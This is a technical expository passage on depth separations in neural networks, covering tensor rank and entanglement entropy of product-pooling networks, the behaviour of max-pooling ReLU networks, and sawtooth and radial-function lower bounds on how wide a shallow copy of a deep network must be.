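If δ shrinks as pairs are added, the number of terms needed for a given loss need not grow exponentially. Suppose δ² = 0.16/n, which is 0.01 at n = 16, as before. With 1,000 pairs, the constant term and the 1,000 single-pair terms together leave a loss of about 1.15%, although an exact copy still needs 2^1000 channels. For any fixed target loss, the number of terms needed is at most a fixed power of n. Theorem 1 applies equally to both families, so a proof of reading (c) has to show that the smaller singular values stay large as well as nonzero.

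Random weights usually give a large H. If the four entries of each pair's matrix are independent draws from a normal distribution, H averages 0.40 bits, so a copy of 100 pairs needs on the order of 2^40 terms, or about a trillion. But trained weights need not resemble random ones.

The proofs rely on the extreme case. *Inductive Bias of Deep Convolutional Networks through Pooling Geometry* (Cohen and Shashua, 2016) shows that the rank is high for almost all weights by exhibiting one setting of the weights where it is high. In that setting, each group of four patches contributes a sum of products of matching features, and the network multiplies the groups together. The nonzero singular values are then all equal, as with δ = 1. The determinant argument extends the high rank to other settings, but it does not show that the singular values stay equal there.

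### Entanglement entropy

Quantum physicists have long measured how far a tensor is from a simple product, because a tensor also describes the state of a many-particle system. *Deep Learning and Quantum Entanglement* (Levine, Yakira and colleagues, 2017) shows that the coefficient tensor of a product-pooling network has the same mathematical form as such a state, with one particle for each patch. The paper adopts three of the physicists' measures. For a given split of the patches into two groups, all three depend only on the singular values of the matricization.

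The Schmidt number is the rank. It is 65,536 for both values of δ.

The geometric measure is the distance from a function to the nearest single product with one factor for each group of patches. If the function is scaled to norm 1, the squared distance is the share of the squared norm outside the largest singular value. For the odd-even split, this share is 99.998% with δ = 1 and 14.7% with δ = 0.1, the same as the losses of one-term copies. Cohen and Shashua also use this distance and note that the rank gives no general lower bound on it.

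The entanglement entropy is −Σ ρ ln ρ, where the ρ are the squared singular values divided by their sum. For the product of pairs and the odd-even split, it equals nH if both are in bits. With 16 pairs, the entropy is 16 bits for δ = 1 and 1.28 bits for δ = 0.1, so it distinguishes two tensors that have the same rank.

It belongs to a family called Rényi entropies, indexed by a number α, in which larger singular values count for more as α rises. The entanglement entropy is the case α = 1. At α = 0, every nonzero singular value counts equally and the result is the logarithm of the rank, which *On the Ordering of Sites in the Density Matrix Renormalization Group* (2021) calls "not useful for approximation". For α between 0 and 1, a lemma in *Many body physics from a quantum information perspective* (2010) bounds the loss ε(D) that remains after keeping D components:

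log ε(D) ≤ ((1 − α)/α) · (S_α − log(D/(1 − α))).

For 16 pairs with δ = 0.1, setting α = ½ gives a bound of 6.6% on the loss from keeping 137 terms. The true loss is 0.05%, so the bound is valid but loose.

No single entropy determines the loss. Adding a small multiple of the all-pairs-agree function to a constant can give a tensor whose largest singular value holds 99% of the squared norm, with the other 65,535 sharing the last 1% equally. Its entropy is only 0.24 bits, less than a fifth of the entropy for δ = 0.1. But 137 terms still leave a loss of almost 1%, about 20 times the loss for δ = 0.1, because the last 1% is divided among so many singular values.

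Physicists call tensor-train decompositions matrix product states, and have shown that narrow ones fail to approximate a state whose entanglement entropy grows in proportion to the number of particles. If the entropy stays constant or grows logarithmically, some states have good narrow approximations and others have none, according to *Classical simulation of noisy quantum circuits via locally entanglement-optimal unravelings* (2025). *Entropy scaling and simulability by Matrix Product States* (2007) constructs a state of bounded entropy that has no good narrow approximation, and also states that have good ones even though their entropy grows as a power of the system's size, with an exponent below one. Low entropy in a trained network would therefore be encouraging, but determining the loss requires the singular values.

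### Which datasets have low entanglement

In *What Makes Data Suitable for a Locally Connected Neural Network?* (2023), Alexander, De La Vega and their colleagues use the entropy to study which datasets a deep tree-shaped tensor network of width R can classify. For each example, they take the outer product of its feature vectors and multiply it by the label (+1 or −1). They then average the results over all examples to get the data tensor. Under their training objective, the network's accuracy depends on how closely its own tensor, after scaling, can match the data tensor.

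The splits that matter for such a tree are contiguous: one half of the inputs against the rest, one quarter against the rest, and so on down to single inputs. If the network comes within distance ε of a tensor of norm 1, the entropy for each of these splits is at most

ln R + 2ε·ln D + 2√(2ε),

where D is the largest rank that the split allows. Conversely, if the entropy is at most ε²·ln R/(2N − 3) for every such split, with N inputs, a network within distance ε exists. The abstract summarizes this as "*if and only if*", but the two thresholds are far apart. With 32 two-valued inputs, R = 100 and ε = 0.1 (a loss of 1%), an entropy above 7.7 nats for the half-and-half split rules out a good fit, while a guarantee requires less than 0.0008 nats. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) The theorem doesn't settle the cases in between.

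Alexander and colleagues prove that part of this gap is unavoidable. They add a tiny multiple of a full-rank tensor to a rank-1 tensor, and the result has almost no entanglement but nearly the largest possible rank. A guarantee based on entropy alone therefore holds only if the entropy approaches zero as the permitted error does. If the singular values beyond the R-th are known to be small, the entropy can be as high as about ln R.

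They tested the theory by scrambling the order of the features in a dataset of spoken commands. As they swapped more features at random, the entanglement for contiguous splits rose and the test accuracy of three kinds of network fell. An algorithm that moves correlated features closer together recovered part of the lost accuracy.

| Test accuracy on spoken commands | Original order | Random order | Rearranged |
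|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 59.8% | 5.5% | 18.0% |
| S4 (a recurrent network) | 69.6% | 9.4% | 30.1% |
| Local attention | 48.1% | 7.8% | 12.9% |

On a version with 50,000 features per recording, rearrangement raised the convolutional network's accuracy from 15.0% to 65.6% and S4's from 18.2% to 82.2%. On CIFAR-10 images, it raised a convolutional network's accuracy only from 35.1% to 38.2%. Unlike the architecture in the proofs, none of the networks in these experiments multiplies in its pooling layers, so the pattern extends beyond that architecture.

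Low entanglement of this kind favours deep local networks, but it does not imply that a shallow copy will be accurate. The product of pairs with δ = 1 is a counterexample. Every contiguous block of two or more inputs in the tree consists of whole pairs, so its entropy is zero, and separating a single input from the rest gives 1 bit. A tree of width 2 therefore represents the function exactly. But a CP sum with Z terms has an entropy of at most log₂ Z bits for every split, and this function has an entropy of 16 bits for the odd-even split.

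Natural images may be similar. Levine and colleagues point out that neighbouring pixels are strongly related, and they recommend networks that can support high entanglement between the two halves of a checkerboard split of the image. This is the split that a shallow copy has the most trouble with. But a network that can support high entanglement may not have it after training. They also remark that one half of the pixels still gives a good idea of what the picture shows, so a classifier may not need to combine the two halves in a complicated way.

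### From coefficients to outputs and decisions

So far, the loss has been an error in coefficients, whereas the user of a surrogate cares about outputs. Let Δ_a be the difference between the original's and the copy's coefficient for the product of features φ_a. The mean squared difference between their outputs is

E[(f − g)²] = Σ_a Σ_b Δ_a·Δ_b·E[φ_a·φ_b].

This equals the sum of the squared coefficient differences if E[φ_a·φ_b] is 1 when a = b and 0 otherwise. That holds when the patches are independent of one another and the features of each patch are orthonormal under the input distribution, meaning that each feature has a mean square of 1 and the product of any two different features averages zero. The features 1 and x are orthonormal when x is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Cohen and Shashua derive the corresponding result for an integral over all inputs, which automatically treats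 the patches as independent.

Features used in practice, such as overlapping Gaussian bumps, are seldom orthonormal. Suppose that each patch has two features with a mean square of 1, and that their product averages 0.1. With 32 independent patches, the squared output error can be anything from 0.03 to 21 times the squared coefficient error. To fix this, as Levine and colleagues note, one can replace the features with orthonormal combinations of them and adjust the first layer's weights to keep the function the same. The rank stays the same but the singular values change, and the new ones measure the output error.

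Dependence between patches is harder to remove. If the two inputs of every pair always agree in real data, the function with δ = 1 always returns 65,536. A single channel can then copy it perfectly, although the best one-term copy has a loss of 99.998% when computed from the coefficients. With δ = 0.1, the function always returns 4.59. A constant would copy it exactly, but the 17-term copy returns 2.6, a loss of 19%, compared with 1.1% on independent inputs. A narrow copy's loss on real data may therefore be far lower or far higher than the loss computed from the coefficients.

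Class decisions change the measure again. Let the original answer "yes" when its output is positive. With δ = 1, that happens only when all 16 pairs agree, so a surrogate that always answers "no" agrees with it on 99.998% of independent random inputs. A shallow network with 17 channels can do better still. It computes

g(x) = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + … + x₃₁x₃₂ − 15,

which is 1 if all the pairs agree and −1 or less otherwise. So the decisions match on every one of the 4.3 billion possible inputs, while copying the scores exactly takes 65,536 channels and copying them with a 10% loss takes 58,983.

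Whether this shortcut works depends on the function. Let each pair contribute −1 if both its inputs are −1, and +1 otherwise. Each bracket is then (1 + x + x′ − xx′)/2, and its two singular values are again equal. The two functions therefore have the same singular values up to scale, and again no 1,000-term copy of the score can have a loss below 98.5%. But their decisions are very different, because the sign of the product now depends on whether the number of pairs with both inputs −1 is odd or even. A constant answer is right barely more than half the time, and comparing a count with a threshold doesn't reproduce an odd-or-even rule.

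*Entanglement and Tensor Networks for Supervised Image Classification* (2020) gives some evidence, from handwritten digits, that accurate classification doesn't require high entanglement. It first considers whether a trained tensor network represents the sum of all the training images of a class, with each image written as a rank-1 tensor. This sum is too entangled for the network to approximate, so the trained network must represent something else. A classifier with entanglement only within separate blocks of 2 × 2 pixels still reached 99.97% accuracy on the training images. That figure measures task accuracy, not fidelity to another network. Low entanglement between blocks also doesn't imply a low CP rank, because a product of many small blocks is the same kind of tensor as the product of pairs.

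### A large CP form with a short description

The CP form of the δ = 1 function has 65,536 equally important products, and dropping a tenth of them removes a tenth of the squared norm. But the function is exactly the product of the agreements of each pair. A person can learn this rule immediately and check it by hand on any input.

The CP form is long because it allows only features of single inputs and one multiplying step, and these restrictions have little to do with what people can follow. Most people would find sixteen comparisons joined by "and" easier to read than even the 17-term sum, although the sum is shallower. The exponential bound holds for this function, even for approximate copies of the score, but it measures only the length of a description in CP form. A function with an exponentially large CP form may be as simple as this one, or it may have no short description in any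 format, as is true of most tensors with arbitrary entries.

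## ReLU networks with max pooling: a separation for only some weights

The networks in the tensor theorem multiply, whereas the usual convolutional network passes each weighted sum through a ReLU and then pools by taking a maximum or an average. Cohen and Shashua (2016), in *Convolutional Rectifier Networks as Generalized Tensor Decompositions*, extended the tensor argument to these ReLU and pooling operations. With max pooling, some deep networks still need exponentially wide shallow copies, but a region of weight space with nonzero volume contains deep networks that a shallow network with a single channel can reproduce.

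### Replacing multiplication with a maximum

The architecture is otherwise unchanged, with N patches and M features per patch. For 32 patches, the deep network again has five hidden layers (depth 6) and the shallow network has one (depth 2). Pooling two values a and b now gives g(a, b) = max(a, b, 0) instead of a·b.

The generalized tensor product ⊗_g is an outer product that uses g in place of multiplication. An ordinary outer product of two nonzero vectors always has rank 1, but here the rank depends on the numbers:

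| Product | Rows of the result | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) ⊗_g (3, 4) | (3, 4) and (3, 4) | 1 |
| (1, 4) ⊗_g (2, 3) | (2, 3) and (4, 4) | 2 |
| (−1, −2) ⊗_g (−3, −4) | (0, 0) and (0, 0) | 0 |

In the top row of the table, both entries of the second vector are larger than both entries of the first, so the first vector does not affect the result.

Max pooling replaces the product with a maximum, so the score is no longer a weighted sum of products of features and the network has no coefficient tensor. Cohen and Shashua instead use a grid tensor, which contains the network's output on each of the M^N inputs that can be built from M chosen sample patches, called templates. A shallow network's grid tensor is given by a CP decomposition with ⊗_g in place of ⊗, and a deep network's by an HT decomposition with the same change.

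If two networks have different grid tensors, they compute different functions, so a lower bound proved on the grid holds generally. The converse requires assuming that the templates are "covering", meaning that outputs off the grid don't matter for classification. Cohen and Shashua argue that about 100 templates are enough for natural images, because 64 Gaussian components capture patches of up to 16 × 16 pixels relatively well. Their results about small copies are therefore about copies that match the original network exactly on the grid.

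### Max pooling is universal and average pooling is not

With max pooling, a shallow network with 2·M^N channels can produce any grid tensor. It uses two channels for each grid input. The first outputs 1 everywhere. The second gives each patch a 0 if it matches the corresponding template and a 1 otherwise, so the maximum is 0 only when every patch matches. Subtracting the second from the first gives a function that is 1 on the chosen input and 0 on all the others.

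With average pooling, neither the shallow nor the deep network is universal at any width. The shallow score is a sum of terms that each depend on one patch, so it can't express interactions between patches. In the deep network, the last pooling step adds a function of the left half of the input to a function of the right half, which rules out interactions between the halves. Letting the shallow network's hidden units take several patches as input doesn't make it universal as long as each window covers less than roughly half of the patches. If the window covers the whole input, the network is an ordinary fully connected one, which is universal.

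Cohen and Shashua therefore compare depths only for max pooling. If a shallow network fails at every width, comparing it with a deep one would not show that depth saves an exponential number of units.

### Deep networks that need a wide copy

To prove that hard cases exist, Cohen and Shashua construct a deep network that checks whether neighbouring patches match. With two templates and two channels, each channel in the first hidden layer outputs 0 for a patch that matches its own template and 1 for any other patch. After pooling, a channel is 0 only if both patches in the pair match its template, so the two channels sum to 1 for a matching pair and 2 for any other. Later layers keep the larger value, so the network outputs 1 if all the pairs match and 2 if any pair does not.

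For 32 patches, the odd-even matricization of the grid tensor has 65,536 rows and columns, with 1 on the diagonal and 2 everywhere else, and its rank is 65,536. Under product pooling, each shallow channel adds at most 1 to the rank, but under max pooling it can add up to M·N/2. The channel's value for the odd-numbered patches is the largest of N/2 numbers, each with M possible values, so it takes at most M·N/2 different values. The same holds for the even-numbered patches. Sorting the rows and columns by these values divides the channel's matrix into at most M·N/2 by M·N/2 blocks, with all entries equal within each block, so its rank cannot exceed M·N/2.

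The shallow copy therefore needs at least

r^(N/2) · 2/(M·N)

channels, where r is again the smaller of M and the width of the first hidden layer. In the example this is 2,048. With 100 features and 100 channels the bound is about 6 × 10^28, but with 100 features and only two channels it is just 41.

Cohen and Shashua write that their lower bounds also rule out "arbitrarily-well approximation". They base this on the Eckart–Young lower bound on the error of a low-rank copy. In general this proves only reading (b), because the singular values could be tiny. In the matching example, however, one singular value is 131,071 and the other 65,535 all equal 1. If every grid input is equally likely, a copy whose loss is 10% of the best constant's needs at least 1,844 channels. The same calculation gives a bound that grows exponentially with N, so reading (c) holds for this function.

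However, as with the product of pairs, a constant output is almost always right. A surrogate that always outputs 2 is wrong only on the rare event that the network was built to detect, and its loss is about four millionths of the loss from always outputting zero.

### Deep networks that collapse

For the opposite result, Cohen and Shashua choose weights that give every odd-numbered patch a value of 1 and every even-numbered patch a value of 0, whatever the templates, so each maximum comes from the odd-numbered patch. Weights near 1 on the left branches of the tree and near 0 on the right make the maximum come from the left branch at every later layer. With two channels per layer and 32 patches, the output is 32 on every grid input.

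If all the weights change slightly, the values near 1 still exceed those near 0, so max pooling still selects the same branches and discards the others. The output can now vary, but only with the first patch. A shallow network with one channel can compute it from that patch alone and so copy it exactly on the grid. With multiplication, even a small factor affects the product, so almost any change in the weights makes the output depend on the other patches as well.

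Because the copy works for every sufficiently small change, the collapsing networks include an open region of weight space. This region has positive measure, so weights drawn at random from a distribution that covers the whole space have a positive chance of landing in it. If one feature is constant and the inputs are bounded, the argument also works for inputs that are not on the grid.

A network that looks at one patch out of 32 is useless as an image classifier. But Cohen and Shashua find a less artificial case in which a shallow network with one channel can again match the deep one. The deep network shares its weights across positions, as ordinary convolutional networks do, every first-layer channel ranks the templates in the same order, and all later weights are positive. The output then depends only on the highest-ranked template present anywhere in the input. A detector that reports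 the strongest sign of an object in an image would work in much the same way.

The pattern stays the same if the copy uses a different type of pooling. The table gives the bounds for 32 patches, two features and two channels in the first hidden layer.

| Pooling in the deep original | Pooling in the shallow copy | Originals to which the bound applies | Minimum channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Product | Almost all | 65,536 |
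| Product | Maximum, with ReLU | Almost all | 2,048 |
| Maximum, with ReLU | Maximum, with ReLU | Some, while others need one channel | 2,048 |
| Maximum, with ReLU | Product | Some, while others need one channel | 65,536 |

Cohen and Shashua call depth efficiency "complete" when it holds for all weight settings outside a set of measure zero. It is complete for product pooling but incomplete for ReLU with max pooling. They take this as a reason to develop better training methods for product-pooling networks, which might then outperform the more common ReLU networks. The incompleteness is good news for someone who wants a small surrogate of a ReLU network with max pooling, because one may exist.

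### How common the hard cases are

Because the product-pooling theorem holds for almost every network, we could apply it to trained networks without examining them. We can't do this for ReLU networks with max pooling, so the theorem alone cannot show whether a particular trained network has a small shallow copy. The collapse result doesn't show this either. It holds on a set of weights with positive measure, which may fill 99% of weight space or a billionth of it, and training does not pick weights uniformly.

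The share of weights that give a separation can depend heavily on width. Pooled values are never negative after a ReLU, so if all the weights into a later layer are negative, that layer outputs zero and so does the whole network. Suppose a convolutional network has 32 patches, shared weights, no bias terms and two channels per layer, and each weight is positive or negative with equal probability. At least 23% of such networks always output zero, and a single channel can copy them. With eight channels per layer, the probability that all the weights into some later layer are negative is about 2 × 10^−19.

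Cohen and Shashua argue, without a full proof, that the share of random networks that are hard cases approaches 100% as the layers get wider. More channels make it more likely that at least one has a high rank, and weighted sums almost never bring the rank back down. The argument is incomplete because no simple rule describes how ⊗_g changes rank. They also simulated 1,000 random networks at each of three widths, with eight patches, three features and weights drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. As the number of channels per layer rose from two to four to eight, the ranks moved towards the maximum of 81. But at this size one shallow channel can supply a rank of up to 12, so even a rank of 81 proves only that a copy needs at least seven channels, fewer than the eight in each layer of the widest originals.

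Among later papers, *Generalized Tensor Models for Recurrent Neural Networks* comes closest to measuring the share. It computed lower bounds on how wide a copy must be for random ReLU recurrent networks that read six patches with ten features each. At every hidden-state size tested, up to eight, some networks had a bound of one channel, but high bounds became more common as the state grew. The paper predicts that with hidden states of 100 to 1,000, all but a negligible set of networks will need exponentially wide copies. This is a long extrapolation, because with six patches and ten features the method can't prove that any network needs more than 34 channels.

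Neither experiment computed ranks for trained networks, and nobody seems to have measured the share for them. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) provides indirect evidence from fully connected networks. It counts activation regions, the pieces of input space on which every unit stays either on or off. The largest possible number of regions grows exponentially with depth, but the average number at random initialization has an upper bound that depends on the total number of units and not on the number of layers. In networks trained on MNIST digits, the count in a two-dimensional slice began near half the square of the number of units, or about 1,800 for 60 units, and changed little over 20 passes through the data. One hidden layer with the same number of units has about as many regions. By this measure, training left these networks far from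 the maximum. But two networks can have equally many regions of very different shapes, so an equal count doesn't imply that one can copy the other.

If some error is acceptable, most random networks of fixed depth may be easy to copy. *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable* (Daniely, Srebro and Vardi, 2023) proves that a wide enough fully connected network with standard random weights is on average close to a polynomial. For a fixed depth and error, the polynomial's degree does not depend on the number of inputs. One hidden layer can approximate such a polynomial with a number of units that grows only as a power of the number of inputs, so reading (c) fails for typical networks of this kind. But that power can be enormous, because the paper's general formula allows a degree above 10^26 for two hidden layers of ReLU units and an error of a tenth of the typical output. The proof also fixes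 the distribution of inputs before drawing the weights, whereas training fits the weights to the inputs.

By contrast, *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, May 2026) shows that most fully connected ReLU architectures have an open set of weights whose functions no shallower network with generic weights can reproduce exactly, however wide it is. The theorem doesn't give the size of this open set of weights. A wide enough shallower network can still approximate these functions as closely as desired on a bounded set of inputs, by universal approximation.

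In principle, one could test a particular trained network by running it on many combinations of odd- and even-numbered patches and computing the rank of the matrix of outputs. With 32 patches and 100 features, one max-pooling channel can add up to 1,600 to the rank. Proving that a copy needs 1,000 channels would therefore require a matrix of rank about 1.6 million, which means running the network on more than two trillion inputs.

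## ReLU functions that shallow networks miss by a constant error

Several theorems about fully connected ReLU networks establish reading (c), that every small copy has a loss above a fixed constant. Each proof assumes something about the function, the inputs or the copy's weights.

### The sawtooth

In 2016 Matus Telgarsky gave the clearest example, a function of a single input. It starts from the tent map T, which rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = ½ and falls back to 0 at x = 1. On this interval two ReLU units compute it exactly:

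T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½).

Applying T to its own output gives two narrower tents, because the inner T takes every value from 0 to 1 as it rises and again as it falls. Each further application doubles the number of tents, so after k applications the graph is a sawtooth with 2^(k−1) tents and 2^k straight pieces. The network that computes it has k hidden layers (depth k + 1) of two units each. At k = 20, it produces 1,048,576 pieces with 40 hidden units.

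The output of a network with a single hidden layer is a weighted sum of its units. Each unit's output bends at only one point, so m units give at most m + 1 linear pieces. The 20-fold sawtooth has 1,048,576 pieces, so an exact copy needs at least 1,048,575 units.

An approximate copy isn't much cheaper. Consider one tent, and a copy whose output is a straight line across all of it. The tent is symmetric, so tilting the line gains no more on one side than it loses on the other, and no line beats the constant ½. That constant has a mean error of ¼ and a mean squared error of 1/12. A copy with m units bends inside at most m of the tents, and on all the others it does no better than the constant. Its loss, as a share of the best constant's squared error, is therefore at least

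1 − m/2^(k−1).

At k = 20, the function has 524,288 tents. A shallow network with 1,000 units has a mean error of at least 0.2495, compared with 0.25 for the constant ½, and a loss of at least 99.8%. A shallow network needs at least 471,860 units to reduce the loss to 10%.

A small network could copy the decisions of the product of pairs, but not its scores. For the sawtooth, it can't copy the decisions either. If the decision is "yes" whenever the original's output is above ½, the 1,000-unit network agrees with the original on at most 50.2% of inputs, compared with 50% for a constant answer.

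A copy with more layers can need far fewer units. A layer of w units can divide each existing piece into at most w + 1 new ones, so L hidden layers of that width make at most (w + 1)^L pieces. For a loss of 10% on the 20-fold sawtooth, a copy with two hidden layers needs at least 686 units in each, and one with four needs at least 26. Two layers of 1,024 units are enough for an exact copy, since each can apply ten of the twenty tent maps at once. For small copies with more layers to fail, the original has to be deeper still. Safran (2026), in *Every Layer Counts*, describes Telgarsky's general theorem as a gap between networks with about k² layers of constant width and networks with about k layers, which need on the order of 2^k units. Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, put the deeper network at about k³ layers. In both descriptions the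 original's depth grows with k, so the theorem does not separate two fixed depths.

The drawback of the k-fold sawtooth is its steepness, with a slope of ±2^k on every piece. At k = 20, moving the input by about a millionth can take the output from 0 to 1. This variation would not appear in data of ordinary precision, such as pixel brightness stored in multiples of 1/256. The tent map turns a multiple of 1/256 into a multiple of 1/128, then of 1/64, and so on. After eight applications the value is 0 or 1, and from the ninth onwards it is always 0, so the constant 0 matches the 20-fold sawtooth exactly on such data.

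### Trading slope against input range and error

A large slope means little by itself, because stretching the input axis reduces it. Safran, Eldan and Shamir (2019), in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, state the general rule. Let f have Lipschitz constant L, the greatest rate at which its output can change with its input. Let the inputs lie within a distance R of the origin, and suppose that every copy of a certain size has a mean squared error of at least ε. Then there are two ways to bring the Lipschitz constant down to 1:

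- Divide the output by L. The inputs stay where they were, but the guaranteed error falls to ε/L².
- Replace f(x) by f(x/L) and spread the inputs out by a factor of L. The guaranteed error stays at ε, but the radius grows to R·L.

Neither change affects the size of the networks, because their weights can absorb the factor. A theorem about a steep function therefore also applies to a gentle function on a very large region, or to a gentle function that the copy must match to within a very small error.

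The first option, dividing the output by L, makes no real difference for surrogates. It also divides the variance by L², so the loss relative to the best constant stays the same. Safran uses the quantity R·L/I, which neither kind of rescaling changes, where I is the difference between the highest and lowest output. This is how many times the output could swing across its whole range between the centre of the region and its edge. For the 20-fold sawtooth, it is about a million.

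### One hidden layer against two

Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir proved the first exponential gap between two fixed depths for ReLU networks, also in 2016, using a radial function, which depends only on the length ‖x‖ of the input. Networks with two hidden layers (depth 3) can approximate such functions easily. The squared length is the sum x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d², so the first layer approximates each square separately, and the second applies a function of one variable to the total. With one hidden layer (depth 2), each unit varies in only one direction, whereas a radial function varies in all of them.

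Eldan and Shamir's function is a sum of about d² thin spherical shells, each with a plus or minus sign. They proved that any network with one hidden layer approximates this function with a squared error above a fixed constant unless its width is exponential in d. The inputs come from a heavy-tailed distribution chosen to make the proof work.

A year later Amit Daniely found a simpler proof for the function sin(πd³⟨x, x′⟩), where ⟨x, x′⟩ is the inner product of two points on the unit sphere. In 100 dimensions, this sine completes a full wave each time the inner product changes by two millionths. The proof assumes the copy's weights are at most 2^d. Safran, Eldan and Shamir quote the result as saying that the copy needs a width of 2^(Ω(d log d)), where Ω hides a constant factor, to reach an error of 1/(50e²π²), or about 0.0003. This is reading (c) with a very low constant. The sine ranges from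 −1 to 1, so this doesn't rule out a small copy with a loss of 1%.

Both functions oscillate faster as the number of inputs grows, so the exponential width might come from the oscillation rather than from the number of inputs.

### Slowly varying functions that one hidden layer can copy

Safran, Eldan and Shamir tested this by holding everything except the dimension fixed. They considered radial functions on the unit ball with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and asked for an error of at most ε at every point. One hidden layer is enough, with a width of at most

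exp(O(ε⁻⁹ · log(d/ε))),

where O hides a constant that depends only on the activation. For any fixed ε this is a fixed power of d, so the exponential gap disappears. Because the guarantee covers the worst case, it holds for every distribution of inputs inside the ball.

The construction begins with units that compute the exponential of a weighted sum. Each unit's output varies along only one direction, but if the directions are random and evenly spread, the average over many units depends almost entirely on ‖x‖. ReLU units can replace the exponential ones, since a few of them approximate any function of one variable. Suitable weighted sums of scaled versions of this average give ‖x‖², ‖x‖⁴ and higher even powers. Any function of ‖x‖ with a bounded slope is close to a weighted sum of such powers.

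The resulting network need not be small in practice. At ε = 0.1, the bound is d raised to a power on the order of a billion. Safran, Eldan and Shamir expect that a better proof could lower the 9, but with their method the width would still grow at least exponentially in 1/ε. They also give a bound of (1/ε)^O(d), which is polynomial in 1/ε when the number of inputs d is fixed, but exponential in d.

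They also prove that no bound can be polynomial in both. One of their hard examples is sin(2πd³‖x‖²)/(2πd³), which is closely related to Daniely's function. Its slope is moderate only because its output is tiny, at most 1/(2πd³) in size. Relative to that output, a small copy's error is at least the same small constant for every d. The function is therefore as hard as before by the measure of loss used for surrogates, and the positive result applies to functions whose output changes gradually over its whole range.

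In 2021, Daniel Hsu and colleagues dropped the restriction to radial functions but fixed the distribution of inputs. As Safran, Reichman and Valiant (2024) describe it in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, Hsu's result covers every function with a constant Lipschitz bound when the inputs are uniform on a cube. For any fixed error, a single hidden layer of polynomially many ReLU units with random weights is very likely to approximate such a function to within that error if one chooses the output weights well.

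A short calculation shows why uniform inputs make copying easier. Every reasonable function on the cube [0, 1]^d is a sum of waves of the form cos(πk₁x₁)·cos(πk₂x₂)·…, where k₁, k₂, … are whole numbers. High-frequency waves are steep, so they contribute little to a function whose slope never exceeds 1. For such a function, dropping every wave with k₁² + k₂² + … above 10 gives a mean squared error below 0.01. Each remaining wave involves at most ten inputs, so the number of waves grows only as d^10. One hidden layer can approximate them all, because a product of cosines is a sum of waves that each vary in a single direction.

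Here too, polynomial growth can produce enormous numbers. For an image of 784 pixels, there are about 2 × 10^22 such waves. A squared error of 0.01 is also a lenient target. Under this distribution, a function with a slope of at most 1 has a variance of at most 1/π², or about 0.10, so the error is at least about 10% of the variance. Specific functions may have much smaller copies, but the general theorem doesn't guarantee a surrogate small enough for anyone to read.

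### A gap without fast oscillation

Hsu's result does not rule out a separation when the inputs are far from uniform, and Safran, Reichman and Valiant found one. Their function takes two strings of d bits, counts the positions where both bits are 1, and outputs 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even. Narrow product-pooling networks also fail on this odd-or-even rule.

A network with two hidden layers and width 2d computes it exactly. The first layer uses two ReLU units for each position to detect whether both bits are 1. The second layer adds up the positions where they are and applies a zigzag function that is 0 at even numbers and 1 at odd ones.

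Shrinking the bit strings to fit in the unit ball makes the function steep, because neighbouring strings end up only 1/(4√d) apart and an output that jumps from 0 to 1 over that distance has a slope that grows with d. Safran, Reichman and Valiant add 2d more coordinates, which the function ignores. In those coordinates, each pair of strings gets its own point, at least 0.4 away from all the others. Inputs with different answers are then at least a fixed distance apart, so the Lipschitz constant doesn't depend on d. They assign the points at random so that the extra coordinates don't help a small network. The inputs are drawn uniformly from tiny cubes placed at these positions.

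If no weight in the copy exceeds C, a squared error of 1/400 or less requires a width of at least exp(Ω(d)) divided by a power of C. The constant ½ has a squared error of ¼, so any narrower copy has more than 1% of the constant's error. Safran, Reichman and Valiant say their method can raise the 1/400 to almost 1/16, which is almost 25% of the constant's error. These bounds don't establish their conclusion that even exponentially many neurons hardly improve on the constant, since a small copy might still have only 30% of the constant's error.

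The proof turns a copy that is right on most inputs into one that is right on all inputs. It replaces each pair of bit strings with longer random strings that have the same odd-or-even answer, for example by permuting the positions or adding an even number of positions where both bits are 1. Averaging the copy's output over many such replacements evens out its errors. The averaged network still has one hidden layer, because permuting and flipping bits only changes that layer's weights. Replacing its units with step functions turns it into a type of circuit, and a classic result shows that such circuits need exponential width for this problem.

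The weight limit is necessary for this proof, but it may matter little to someone training a surrogate. If a small copy exists only with exponentially large weights, gradient descent would need exponentially many stable steps to reach it. The inputs are more unusual than the weight limit, because they cluster around exponentially many isolated points.

### A gap at every depth

For ten years after Eldan and Shamir's result, nobody had an exponential gap between two fixed depths when the shallower network had more than one hidden layer. Safran found one for every pair of neighbouring depths in August 2026. For every number of hidden layers k ≥ 2 and every number of inputs d ≥ 2, there is a function that a network with k hidden layers (depth k + 1) computes exactly with a width of at most C·d⁴, where C is a constant. Every copy with k − 1 hidden layers (depth k) has a squared error of at least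 1/24 if its width is at most

2^d / (2d(k − 1)),

and the copy may use any weights.

The proof extends the tent argument to many dimensions. It starts with a single tent, 1 − |x₁|, on a small cube. Each additional hidden layer places 2^d copies of everything built so far in tiny cubes near the corners of a larger cube. Shifting the corners slightly ensures that no flat boundary cuts through more than d of the tiny cubes.

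Every ReLU unit in the copy's first layer switches on or off along one flat boundary. With w units, at most w·d of the 2^d cubes contain a switch. On all the other cubes the first layer does nothing but add and multiply by constants, so it merges with the next layer, and the copy has effectively lost a hidden layer. Repeating the argument removes one layer at a time, until only a linear function faces a single tent. As with the sawtooth, that function has a squared error of at least 1/12. The loss is therefore at least

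(1 − w·d/2^d)^(k−1),

relative to the best constant, and an error of 1/24 is a loss of 50%.

With 100 inputs, an original with four hidden layers is at most 10^8 × C units wide. A copy with three hidden layers needs more than 2 × 10^27 units in its widest layer for its loss to fall below 50%. With a trillion units in each layer, its loss is still above 99.99999%.

The drawback of this construction is its enormous input range. The cubes must be extremely small compared with the distances between them so that no boundary cuts too many. When Safran rescales the function to have a slope of at most 1, every input is farther than 2^(c(k−1)d³) from the origin, for some unspecified constant c. If c were 1, an input with just eleven coordinates would already have values too large for standard 64-bit arithmetic to represent. Shrinking the region back to the unit ball makes the function exponentially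 steep. In either case, R·L/I grows as 2^(Θ(d³)) (Θ means up to constant factors), far beyond the sawtooth's 2^k.

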